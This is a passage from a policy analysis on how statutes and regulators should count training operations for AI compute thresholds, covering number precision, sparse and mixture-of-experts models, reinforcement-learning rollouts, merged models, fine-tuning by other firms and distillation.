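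The other rule gives lower-precision operations less weight. Keep the Future Human, a policy essay, suggests using 16-bit operations as the standard unit, with conversion factors for other precisions. The natural factor is the number of bits divided by 16, so a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit operation.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 four-bit operations. Under equal counting it is over the 10^26 threshold. Under weighting its total is

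1.2 × 10^26 × 4/16 = 3 × 10^25

which is less than a third of the threshold. The developer could perform 4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. At the growth rate from the first section, about fourfold a year, the choice of rule is worth a year of progress.

American export controls on advanced chips already weight operations by bit length. The Commerce Department simplified these controls in October 2023 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). They multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations to get its "total processing performance". The A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second gets the same score for both formats. This makes sense for a chip, because the regulator wants one score for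 a machine that can work in several formats.

For a training run, weighting operations by precision turns the count into a rough measure of chip time. If speed doubles whenever precision halves, all runs that occupy the same chips for the same time have the same weighted count. This does not hold for the Blackwell product with the sixfold speed-up, where a month of 4-bit training would have a weighted total 50% higher than a month of 16-bit training.

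One argument for measuring chip time is that compute thresholds spare small firms because chip time is expensive. If operations count equally at every precision, a cluster that used to perform 3 × 10^25 operations in a given time can perform 1.2 × 10^26 after switching to 4 bits, at about the same cost, so more developers will cross the threshold. But compute thresholds exist mainly to find capable models, and a statute can protect small firms more directly with a revenue test, as California and New York do.

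### Which rule follows capability better

Weighting by bits assumes that a 4-bit operation adds a quarter as much to a model's capability as a 16-bit one. The training results above make that hard to believe. The two 12-billion-parameter models were trained with the same number of operations and were about equally capable, yet a weighted count would give the 4-bit model half the total of the 8-bit one.

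Equal counting isn't exactly right either. A small gap in prediction error can matter more than it appears to, because error falls slowly as compute grows, and a developer may need noticeably more than 1% extra compute to close a 1% gap. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat the loss from low precision as a cut in the model's effective number of parameters. In that approach, a run at precision *P* is worth about

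C = 6 × f(*P*) × N × D

where f(*P*) is the share of each parameter's value that survives. Equal counting sets f at 1 for every precision. Weighting by bits sets it at *P*/16, a straight line.

The measured relationship looks like a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a function of this shape because extra bits bring diminishing returns. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training down to 1 bit and found that 4-bit models offered a better trade-off than models at any higher precision. This suggests that a 4-bit parameter is worth more than a quarter of a 16-bit one.

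For illustration, if f(*P*) = 1 − e^(−*P*/3), with the 3 chosen for convenience, then f is 0.74 at 4 bits and almost 1 at 16 bits. The run of 1.2 × 10^26 four-bit operations would then be worth about 8.9 × 10^25 sixteen-bit ones. Counting all operations equally overstates this figure by about a third, while weighting them by bits understates it by a factor of three.

An agency could adopt a curve like this as its rule and publish a weight for each precision. These weights would probably not last, because the right weight depends on the training method as well as the number of bits. Agrusa and colleagues narrowed the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training by 0.36 percentage points on their mixture-of-experts model without changing the format. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes understanding of the subject as still mostly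 empirical, so any weights would rest on whichever experiments were newest.

"Bit length" is also ambiguous. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so the average is 4.5 bits per number, and the sums are in 32 bits. A chip may also store numbers at one precision and calculate at another. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with 4-bit parameters on a chip that has no 4-bit circuits, so the software has to unpack the numbers first. A weighting rule would have to specify which bit length to use, and developers would need records for each layer. If 15% of the operations in the example were 16-bit and the rest 4-bit, the weighted total would be 4.35 × 10^25 instead of 3 × 10^25.

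The United States used a formula of this kind until 2006, when the Commerce Department abandoned a supercomputer measure that adjusted for operations on short numbers. The department explained in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the measure could not distinguish ordinary commercial machines from specialised ones.

Weighting also encourages more gaming. Under weighting, a developer that moves from 16 bits to 4 cuts its count by three-quarters and saves money, while the model loses little. Equal counting gives developers a reason to use fewer operations at higher precision, but this is expensive. On the illustrative curve, the developer in the example could stay under the threshold and get an equally good model from 8.9 × 10^25 sixteen-bit operations, but it would need about three times as much chip time. Equal counting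 is the better rule, and the agency can adopt it without a table of weights.

### Arithmetic that is neither integer nor floating-point

The American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The model clause avoids the EU's narrower wording. Researchers have already developed ways to train models with 8-bit integers.

The American wording is also hard to apply to binary networks, in which each parameter is either +1 or −1. If the inputs are ordinary integers, multiplying by a parameter only keeps or flips the input's sign, and the chip then adds the results. Those additions are plainly integer operations. But if the inputs are also +1 or −1, the chip can check whether the bits in each pair match and count the matches instead of doing ordinary arithmetic. Engineers call the comparison a logic operation, and a chip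 can compare 64 pairs with one instruction.

A developer could report those 64 comparisons as one operation, or as none, arguing that logic is neither integer nor floating-point arithmetic. The better count is 128, because each pair of bits involves two operations: comparing the bits serves as a multiplication, and counting the matches serves as an addition. Under the model clause, the agency could write that a step counts as a multiplication or addition if it produces the same result as one, whatever circuit performs it.

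Keep the Future Human raises the possibility of counting the elementary logic steps inside the chip, which would cover every number format, but it acknowledges that these counts are not commonly available. Counting logic steps would also bring back weighting by precision in a stronger form, since a 16-bit multiplication needs many more steps than a 4-bit one.

### Why an energy ratio is not a count

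BitNet, a design Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, uses 1-bit parameters. Erben and colleagues suggest in a footnote that its compute formula could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They start from estimates that arithmetic uses 7.66 picojoules for a 16-bit model and 0.20 for BitNet. Dividing 6 by the ratio of these figures, 38.3, gives about 0.16.

The calculation is correct, but it gives the number of 16-bit operations that would use as much energy as BitNet, not the number of operations BitNet performs. A more efficient chip would change the result even if it performed the same arithmetic. The study quotes energy savings for BitNet of between 8.8 and 38.8 times, which by the same method would give results from 0.68ND to 0.15ND.

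An actual count gives a very different answer. Assume a chip that flips signs at no cost, so that multiplying by a parameter takes no operation:

- The forward pass needs one addition per parameter for each token, or N.
- Tracing the error back to the layer's inputs uses the same 1-bit parameters and needs another N.
- Finding how each parameter should change involves no 1-bit parameters, because it multiplies the layer's inputs by the errors. It still needs a multiplication and an addition, or 2N.

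The total is 4ND, a third less than 6ND. If the rule counts a sign flip as a multiplication, as the wording suggested above would, the total is 6ND again. A model at 1.2 × 10^26 by the ordinary formula would be at 8 × 10^25 if sign flips are not counted as multiplications, 1.2 × 10^26 if they are, and about 3 × 10^24 by the energy ratio. The energy method would raise the effective threshold to nearly 4 × 10^27.

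The footnote also conflicts with the rest of the study. Eight-bit arithmetic uses less energy than 16-bit, so a consistent energy-based method would discount it too, but the study's annex counts all precisions equally. The main text advises developers to calculate the operations they actually perform, and an agency should follow that advice and ignore the footnote. A legislature that wants to regulate energy use can set a threshold in joules.

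### Active or total parameters

Sparse models skip part of the computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, such a layer has 512 experts, and the router sends each token to 22 of them.

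DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

and with total parameters it gives

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

The two results differ by a factor of 18 and fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Newer models show gaps of similar size or larger:

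| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | 6ND with active | 6ND with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
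| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most awkward case. Counting only active parameters puts its pre-training compute just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so a modest amount of post-training would take it over. Counting total parameters puts its pre-training compute at more than three times the American threshold.

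A law that counts operations has to use active parameters. The formula with total parameters counts multiplications that the chips never perform, because each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the pre-training of V3. Even at their top 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed only about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time, less than a third of the total-parameter figure.

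The European Commission guidelines reach the same result, though this is easy to miss. Under the guidelines, developers must estimate the operations performed, but one version of the formula provided uses the model's total parameter count. That version is only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer that applied it to a mixture-of-experts model would greatly overstate the model's compute. Erben and colleagues state explicitly that N means active parameters, and a binding rule should do the same.

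The rule should also refer to the parameters active during training, because published figures usually describe the finished model in use, and some developers train extra parts alongside it. The Nemotron and DeepSeek models, for example, have modules trained to predict several tokens ahead, and the operations used to train those modules should be counted.

### Do unused parameters add capability?

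The objection to counting only active parameters is that a model benefits from all its experts, even though it uses only a few at a time. Different experts can hold different knowledge, so a sparse model should do better than a dense one that performs the same number of operations. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* cites better accuracy per active parameter as a reason for using the design. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the smaller Flash model's weaker results on knowledge tests to its smaller parameter count.

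The objection is right about the direction of the effect, but the evidence doesn't show how large it is. V4-Flash has both fewer active parameters and fewer total parameters than V4-Pro, so comparing the models can't separate their effects. Flash also came close to Pro on reasoning tasks when it had more time to think. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base model of Flash's successor matches V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters, and attributes this partly to better training data.

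Counting only active parameters leaves developers a way to avoid the threshold. A developer can add experts while keeping the number used per token the same, which improves the model with almost no increase in counted operations. The extra experts require more memory and more communication between chips, which limits how many can be added, but DeepSeek's move from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion total parameters suggests that developers are not yet close to that limit.

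Counting by total parameters would make the threshold easier to avoid. Some designs pass each token through the same layers several times. A model that used 100 billion parameters four times per token would perform as many operations as a dense model with 400 billion, but the total-parameter formula would give it a quarter of the count. Developers would have a reason to build such models even if they were no better.

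As a compromise, the agency could use the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts, which for DeepSeek-V3 is about 158 billion and gives 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That might be closer to the model's real capability, but it would estimate capability rather than count operations, and nobody could check it against the work the chips did. It would also be hard to defend in court under a statute that covers models "trained using more than 10^26 operations". If legislators think large sparse models are falling outside the law, they can add a separate test for total parameters.

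The discussion above applies to a model that a developer trains as one mixture of experts from the start. Joining separately trained models also raises the question of whose computation to add up.

### Skipped zeros and multiplied zeros

Sparsity can also work at a much finer scale. In the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia's chips support, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip stores the other two and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero, which can double its speed. Erben and colleagues would count only operations that involve non-zero parameters.

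Skipping half the work throughout training halves the total number of operations, but developers may not be able to skip it everywhere. Suppose a run would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations with no skipping. If the chip skips half the multiplications in every step, the total is 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. If it skips half in the forward pass and in tracing errors back to the inputs, but calculates in full how each parameter should change, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that claims a discount for 2:4 sparsity should therefore have to show which calculations the chip shortened.

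Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, appear to take the opposite view. They want to count multiplications and additions by zero, even though the finished model did not need them in theory, because the hardware performs them and developers often use the zeros to improve the model. One of their examples is dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

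Much of the disagreement disappears if the rule counts only the operations the chip performs. Hardware that uses 2:4 sparsity skips the multiplications for pruned weights, so they are not counted. Ordinary dropout does not reduce the count, because the chip still multiplies by the zeros.

They still differ over a model that has many zero parameters but runs on a chip that doesn't skip them. Erben and colleagues' proposed wording would exclude the multiplications by zero, while Casper and colleagues would count them. Counting them is safer, because otherwise a developer could set parameters to zero and claim a lower count without saving any chip time. To check that claim, an inspector would also have to examine the model's parameter values, because records of chip use would show only that the multiplications took place.

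## Which computation to add up: training stages, merged models and fine-tuning

Once an agency has defined an operation, it has to decide which operations count toward a model's total. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later continues the pre-training with another 1 × 10^25. In reinforcement learning, it uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate rollouts and 1 × 10^25 to update the parameters. Abandoned training runs use another 2 × 10^25. The developer has performed 1.4 × 10^26 operations in all, but a rule that excluded rollouts and abandoned runs would put the model at 9 × 10^25, below the American threshold.

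### Four tests for inclusion

Erben and colleagues count computation that contributes directly to updates of the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they count operations that either update those parameters or create training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second test separates material made for one model at one point in its training from material that any developer could reuse, such as an ordinary dataset.

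The European Commission guidelines use a broader test that counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. A developer uses this test to determine whether its model is above 10^25 operations. For models below that level, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a project uses to develop a model, including data preparation and versions that the developer throws away. They would exempt computation used only to reduce risks to society, and computation behind open resources that the developer gets free from others. A developer could abuse the second exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as an open resource, so they suggest that regulators still count the computation behind anything the same developer released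 in the previous six months or so.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several leading developers, sets out the industry's position in its *Issue Brief*. The brief treats separately trained parts as one model only if the developer has also trained them together, at least partly, from input to final output ("end-to-end"). It excludes abandoned versions and repeated calculations and doesn't mention rollouts. Casper and colleagues object that rules like these would let developers keep a large part of their work out of the count.

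| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | In | In | In | In |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | In | In | In | In |
| Rollouts | In | In | In | Not addressed |
| Running a reward model | In | In, under the general test | In | Not addressed |
| Training a separate reward model | Out | Out | In | Out, by implication |
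| Discarded runs | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Recomputed activations | Not addressed | Out | In | Out |
| Safety-only training | In | In | Out, if justified | No exemption |

For the developer above, counting only parameter updates gives (7 + 1 + 1) × 10^25, or 9 × 10^25 operations. Adding rollouts brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, the result under both Erben and colleagues' test and the Commission's. Adding the abandoned runs brings it to 1.4 × 10^26, the figure Casper and colleagues would use. The Forum's brief could support either of the two lower totals, depending on whether generating a rollout counts as part of training.

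### Fine-tuning part of a model

All four tests count fine-tuning, but the usual formula can mislead. Developers often freeze most of a model's parameters and adjust only a small set. Of the usual 6N operations per token, only the 2N that find how each parameter should change shrink with the adjustable share. Up to 4N still run through the frozen layers. If 1% of the parameters are adjustable, the total for D tokens is about

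(2 + 2 + 0.02) × ND = 4.02ND

A developer that put only the adjustable parameters into C = 6ND would report 0.06ND, about 1/67 of the operations it performed. The rule should therefore state that operations in frozen layers count.

### Rollouts and the models that grade them

Generating a rollout takes 2N operations per token, and training on it takes the usual 6N, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N operations per rollout token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N because it adds a forward pass through a reference model, a frozen earlier copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. Generating rollouts therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning under the first formula and a fifth under the second.

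In the example they make up three-quarters. This can happen when a developer generates many more tokens than it trains on. If it generates *k* tokens for each token it uses in an update, then

rollout operations / update operations = 2N*k* / 6N = *k*/3

and a ratio of three means that the developer trains on one token in nine. Discarding so much isn't necessarily wasteful. If a model gets the same score on every attempt at a question, for instance, comparing the attempts teaches it nothing.

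In game-playing systems, generating training data can take hundreds of times as many operations as learning from it. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play Go against itself. The system searched through possible continuations before each move, then learned from the moves it chose. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and that training on that move took 10^11. A rule that counted only training updates would miss 99.8% of these operations. If a language model developer reached the same ratio, it could use about 5.4 × 10^28 operations in total before reaching a 10^26 threshold under that rule.

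Rollouts belong in the count because the training updates depend on them and they have little value for any other model. Erben and colleagues' second question covers them for that reason. The rule should also include rejected rollouts, since generating many attempts and keeping the best is one way to improve training. The European Commission guidelines already count rejected samples when the generated data isn't public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the operations for all 100.

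Grading the rollouts also takes computation. Sometimes a simple program grades them, for example by running software tests, but often another neural network, called a reward model, does. A reward model the same size as the model being trained adds about 2N operations for each token it reads. These operations should count because they produce a training signal for the trained model's own answers.

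Whether to count the training of a reward model is harder to decide. The Commission excludes it, even though a better grader plainly contributes to capability. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind policy staff in 2025, reported that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Erben and colleagues exclude the training of a frozen grader but include it where two models improve each other during training. This rule is workable, and it means that if a developer keeps retraining the grader on the new model's rollouts, both sets of updates count toward the project's total. A general grader used to train many models raises the same difficulty as a teacher model in distillation.

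### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

These choices matter because reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training. According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, probably used less than 10% as much compute for reasoning training as its likely base, GPT-4o, had used for pre-training. But compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training couldn't keep up that pace for long, because one more tenfold increase from 10% would make the two stages equal, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the developer's whole budget.

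The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes a "massive shift" from larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

*Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tools company Cursor, describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor attributes 85% of the model's compute to the additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes continued pre-training, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Cursor also isn't typical of frontier developers, because it specialised another company's model.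 Public figures for the largest models are scarce. In 2025, Erben and colleagues knew of no leading developer of reasoning models except DeepSeek that had shared details of how it divided its compute.

Reinforcement learning's share of cost or chip time also overstates its share of operations. In estimates from March 2026, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. If reinforcement learning takes half the chip time and runs at half the efficiency of pre-training, it accounts for a third of the operations.

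Even so, an agency should plan for reinforcement learning to reach half the total. At that share, a rule that ignored reinforcement learning would have an effective threshold of 2 × 10^26. A rule that counted the updates but not the rollouts would have an effective threshold of about 1.14 × 10^26 if rollouts were a quarter of reinforcement learning computation, and 1.6 × 10^26 if they were three-quarters.

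### Cut-offs for small stages

Several proposals would let developers ignore stages below a certain share of the total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on a finding that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain of about 2% over pre-training performance once it reaches 14.4%. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, reasoning that compute thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten.

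Both cut-offs are too generous for a legal threshold. Under the 15% proposal, a developer with a base model at 9 × 10^25 operations could add 1.3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning without crossing the threshold, although the sum is 1.03 × 10^26. Under the 20% allowance, the developer in the main example might leave out its later pre-training and its reinforcement-learning updates, which together make up 17% of its 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It would then report exactly 10^26 and fall outside the American laws, which apply only above that figure.

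Small training stages can also have large effects. According to Epoch AI, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions after its modest extra training and with more computation per answer, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but it gives little support to a rule that treats 10% of the compute as negligible.

It is still sensible to allow some approximation. For Tülu 405B, an open model based on Llama, Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 0.001% of the base model's compute. Measuring this exactly would be a waste of effort. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. That is a better figure, but a developer within 5% of the threshold should have to do the full calculation.

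### Discarded runs and recomputed results

Casper and colleagues want to count abandoned runs because developers learn from them and often choose the final model from several candidates. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues treat failed experiments as general research.

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research and development compute. If a company uses a third of that compute on the final run, counting all of it would triple the model's total, and a run of 3.4 × 10^25 operations would cross the 10^26 line. The company would also have to divide shared research among its models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some basic research will always fall in a grey area.

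One test of an exclusion is whether a developer could move capability-building work into it. Discarded runs offer little opportunity for this, because the developer throws away the resulting parameters. Training ten full-size candidates and keeping the best takes ten times as much compute as training one, usually for a small gain. The agency can therefore leave discarded runs out of the count, provided that nothing from them ends up in the finished model. If a run fails at 4 × 10^25 operations and the developer restarts from a copy saved at 3 × 10^25, the first 3 × 10^25 still counts and only the last 1 × 10^25 is excluded.

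Recomputed activations are also safe to exclude. Activations are intermediate results from the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so many developers delete some of them and recompute them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from 6N to 8N operations per token, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would become 1.2 × 10^26. A developer with more memory could produce the same model without the extra operations.

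Recomputation differs from the multiplications by zero that the rule on sparse models should count. It only repeats a result the computer already had, and the developer's training settings show how much recomputation occurred.

### The dispute over safety training

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, testing for national security risks and training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without an exemption, a developer close to the threshold might do less of this work to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues recognise that companies could pass off ordinary improvements as safety work, so each claim would need a detailed justification that an auditor could check.

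Erben and colleagues oppose exempting training based on its purpose. They argue that safety and capability are often hard to separate, and that safety techniques can improve capabilities. For example, a model that has learned to follow instructions reliably is both easier to control and more useful.

The incentive that worries Casper and colleagues is real but probably small. *Thomson* (2026) gives one of the few public figures, for a family of models that its developer made by continuing to train existing ones. The stage that adjusted the larger model's values took 5.11 × 10^20 operations, about 1/900 of that model's total of 4.60 × 10^23. That stage isn't purely safety training, and this is only one project. But if the share is similar at the frontier, an exemption would matter only to a developer within about 0.1% of the threshold, and that developer could cut the same amount almost anywhere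 else in training.

The exemption would also be easy to exploit. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for harmlessness and helpfulness in the same run, so a developer could attribute most of the operations to harmlessness. The better rule counts all training that updates the model's parameters, whatever its purpose, and excludes tests. The Commission already excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under this rule, a developer has no reason to test less, and the agency doesn't have to judge the motive behind a training run.

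### Models that a developer joins together

Developers can also create a model by combining the parameters of existing ones. The simplest method averages several copies saved during one training run. This adds almost nothing to the count, because the computation used to train each copy includes the computation used to train the earlier ones.

Averaging copies that the developer has trained separately is more complicated. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, makes three copies, gives each another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of specialised training, and averages the results. Adding up the three models' full histories gives 2.25 × 10^26, but that counts the base three times. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and then add each specialisation:

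6 × 10^25 + 3 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.05 × 10^26

They also add the totals when a developer fuses separately trained models for text and images. But when ten models are joined as a mixture of experts, as in the first section, they count only the largest total. They reason that such a mixture mostly reuses abilities its parts already have, much like a system that sends each question to the most suitable of several separate models. They would reconsider if developers began to exploit the rule.

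The European Commission guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights, so combining ten models of 10^25 operations each gives a total of 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same result if the developer trains the combined model further, which a mixture-of-experts model usually needs for its router. If the models remain separate and a program chooses among them, the Forum counts each on its own, as do Erben and colleagues.

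Adding up the computation used to train every component model is the better rule when their weights are joined. The sum probably overstates the merged model's capability, because merging tends to bring diminishing returns, and the rule may discourage some useful research. But a statute that counts operations should count those that produced the finished parameters. Taking only the largest model's total replaces the count with a guess about capability. It also makes the result depend on labels, because a developer that called its specialised models "experts" would report far less computation than one that averaged them.

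An agency could cover all these cases with one rule that counts each operation once if its results are part of the finished model's parameters. The rule also covers successive releases on one base. Suppose the base took 7 × 10^25 operations and each release takes another 2 × 10^25. If the second release is built on the first, the totals are 9 × 10^25 for the first and 1.1 × 10^26 for the second. If both are built directly on the base, each totals 9 × 10^25.

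Adding up the computation used to train joined models creates one absurd result. A student could download three open models of 4 × 10^25 operations each, combine them with very little computation, and have a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The count would be correct, but a legislature probably did not intend to cover that student.

### Who answers for a model that another firm fine-tunes

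Companies face a version of the student's problem whenever they fine-tune someone else's model. SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, says this count appears to be cumulative and gives Airbnb as an example. Airbnb has revenue above $500 million and uses Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb took a Qwen model that was above the threshold and fine-tuned it for customer service, it might become a large frontier developer. It might not know that it had, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used.

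The opposite reading relies on SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, which refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill became law, emphasises that only that person's own use counts, and concludes that firms that customise another company's model have no duties. A reader replied that the cumulative clause seems to include the original training run. Both readings are plausible. Curl warns that without a cumulative count, companies such as Cursor and the legal AI firm Harvey could deploy near-frontier models with little oversight.

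As a compromise, Curl would keep the cumulative count but limit the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but it would also start a new dispute about what "substantial" means. Curl expects California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the Legislature.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes the provider of the new version, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The Commission chose a ratio because fine-tuning on the same data takes more operations for a larger model. Cursor would clearly meet this test because it contributed 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, or 5.7 times as much as the original training.

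A ratio works badly for the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, another firm could add 9 × 10^25, almost enough to train a frontier model from scratch, and stay below one-third. The criterion also misses models that cross the threshold through a modest addition. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold, but neither firm meets the numerical test for responsibility. The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so it could still act if the modification changed the model significantly.

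If the second firm can neither learn nor estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is already a systemic-risk model, the EU's category for the most powerful models, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. The developer of *Thomson* used 4.60 × 10^23 operations, so if it had started from a model of unknown compute, it would become a provider only if that model was not a systemic-risk model.

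California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, a model fine-tuned with less would have been only a "covered model derivative", which would have protected firms that customise a model for their own use. But the figure applied only if the original was a covered model, so the bill would not have caught a model trained by one firm and fine-tuned by another if each stayed below the covered-model threshold but their combined operations exceeded it.

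The next table applies these approaches to four modifications, using a threshold of 10^26 and assuming SB 1047's cost tests are met. The last column shows a possible alternative, in which the second firm is responsible for the model if the combined total exceeds the threshold and the firm's own share exceeds 10^25.

| Original model | Second firm adds | SB 53, cumulative | SB 53, own operations only | One-third criterion | SB 1047 fine-tuning figure | Own share above 10^25 |
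|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The alternative excludes the customer-service model and the student's merger but covers the three large modifications. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would need about seven million hours to perform 10^25 operations, so no firm would reach that figure by accident. The limit would still not cover changes that use little compute but make a model more dangerous, such as training it to ignore its safeguards.

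Casper and colleagues would instead leave an open model's compute out of the second firm's count. They argue that the model's history is often impossible to trace and that anyone can already use it. But a firm that adds 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 7 × 10^25 may produce a much more capable model than the one everyone else can download. The law should cover the new model even though the original was freely available.

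Tracing a model's origin is still a serious problem. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that Cursor released Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The connection became public only after Kimi employees examined the model. A rule that counts compute cumulatively therefore needs to make developers tell the agency which model they built on, and to allow estimates of that model's compute when its developer hasn't published a figure.

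An agency with power only over counting can't settle who is responsible. It can decide that the original model's operations belong in the total, but choosing which company has to comply is a decision about legal duties. The model clause would therefore need another subsection:

> (g) If a person further trains a model that another person developed, the count for the resulting model includes the operations each person used. The person that performs the further training is the developer of the resulting model if the further training alone used more than 10^25 operations.

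## Distillation and synthetic data

A firm that fine-tunes another company's model starts from that model's parameters, so the earlier training is part of the new model. Distillation instead transfers ability through a teacher model's outputs, and the student model can start from random parameters. A rule that counts earlier training only when parameters are carried over therefore leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, even when that compute is far above the threshold.

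### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, the text itself supplies the right answer. When a sentence runs "She poured the tea into a cup", the training program raises the probability that the model gives to "cup" and treats every other word as wrong. If *q* is the model's probability, the error on that token is

error = −log *q*(cup)

Soft-label distillation replaces the single right answer with the teacher's probabilities. The teacher might give 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug" and 5% to "pot", with the rest spread over other words. The student learns to match the whole list:

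error = −[*p*(cup) log *q*(cup) + *p*(mug) log *q*(mug) + …]

where *p* is the teacher's probability. One sentence now shows the student that "mug" would also have been reasonable, which it would otherwise have to pick up from many sentences. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give this as one of several explanations for why distillation works and note that researchers haven't settled on one.

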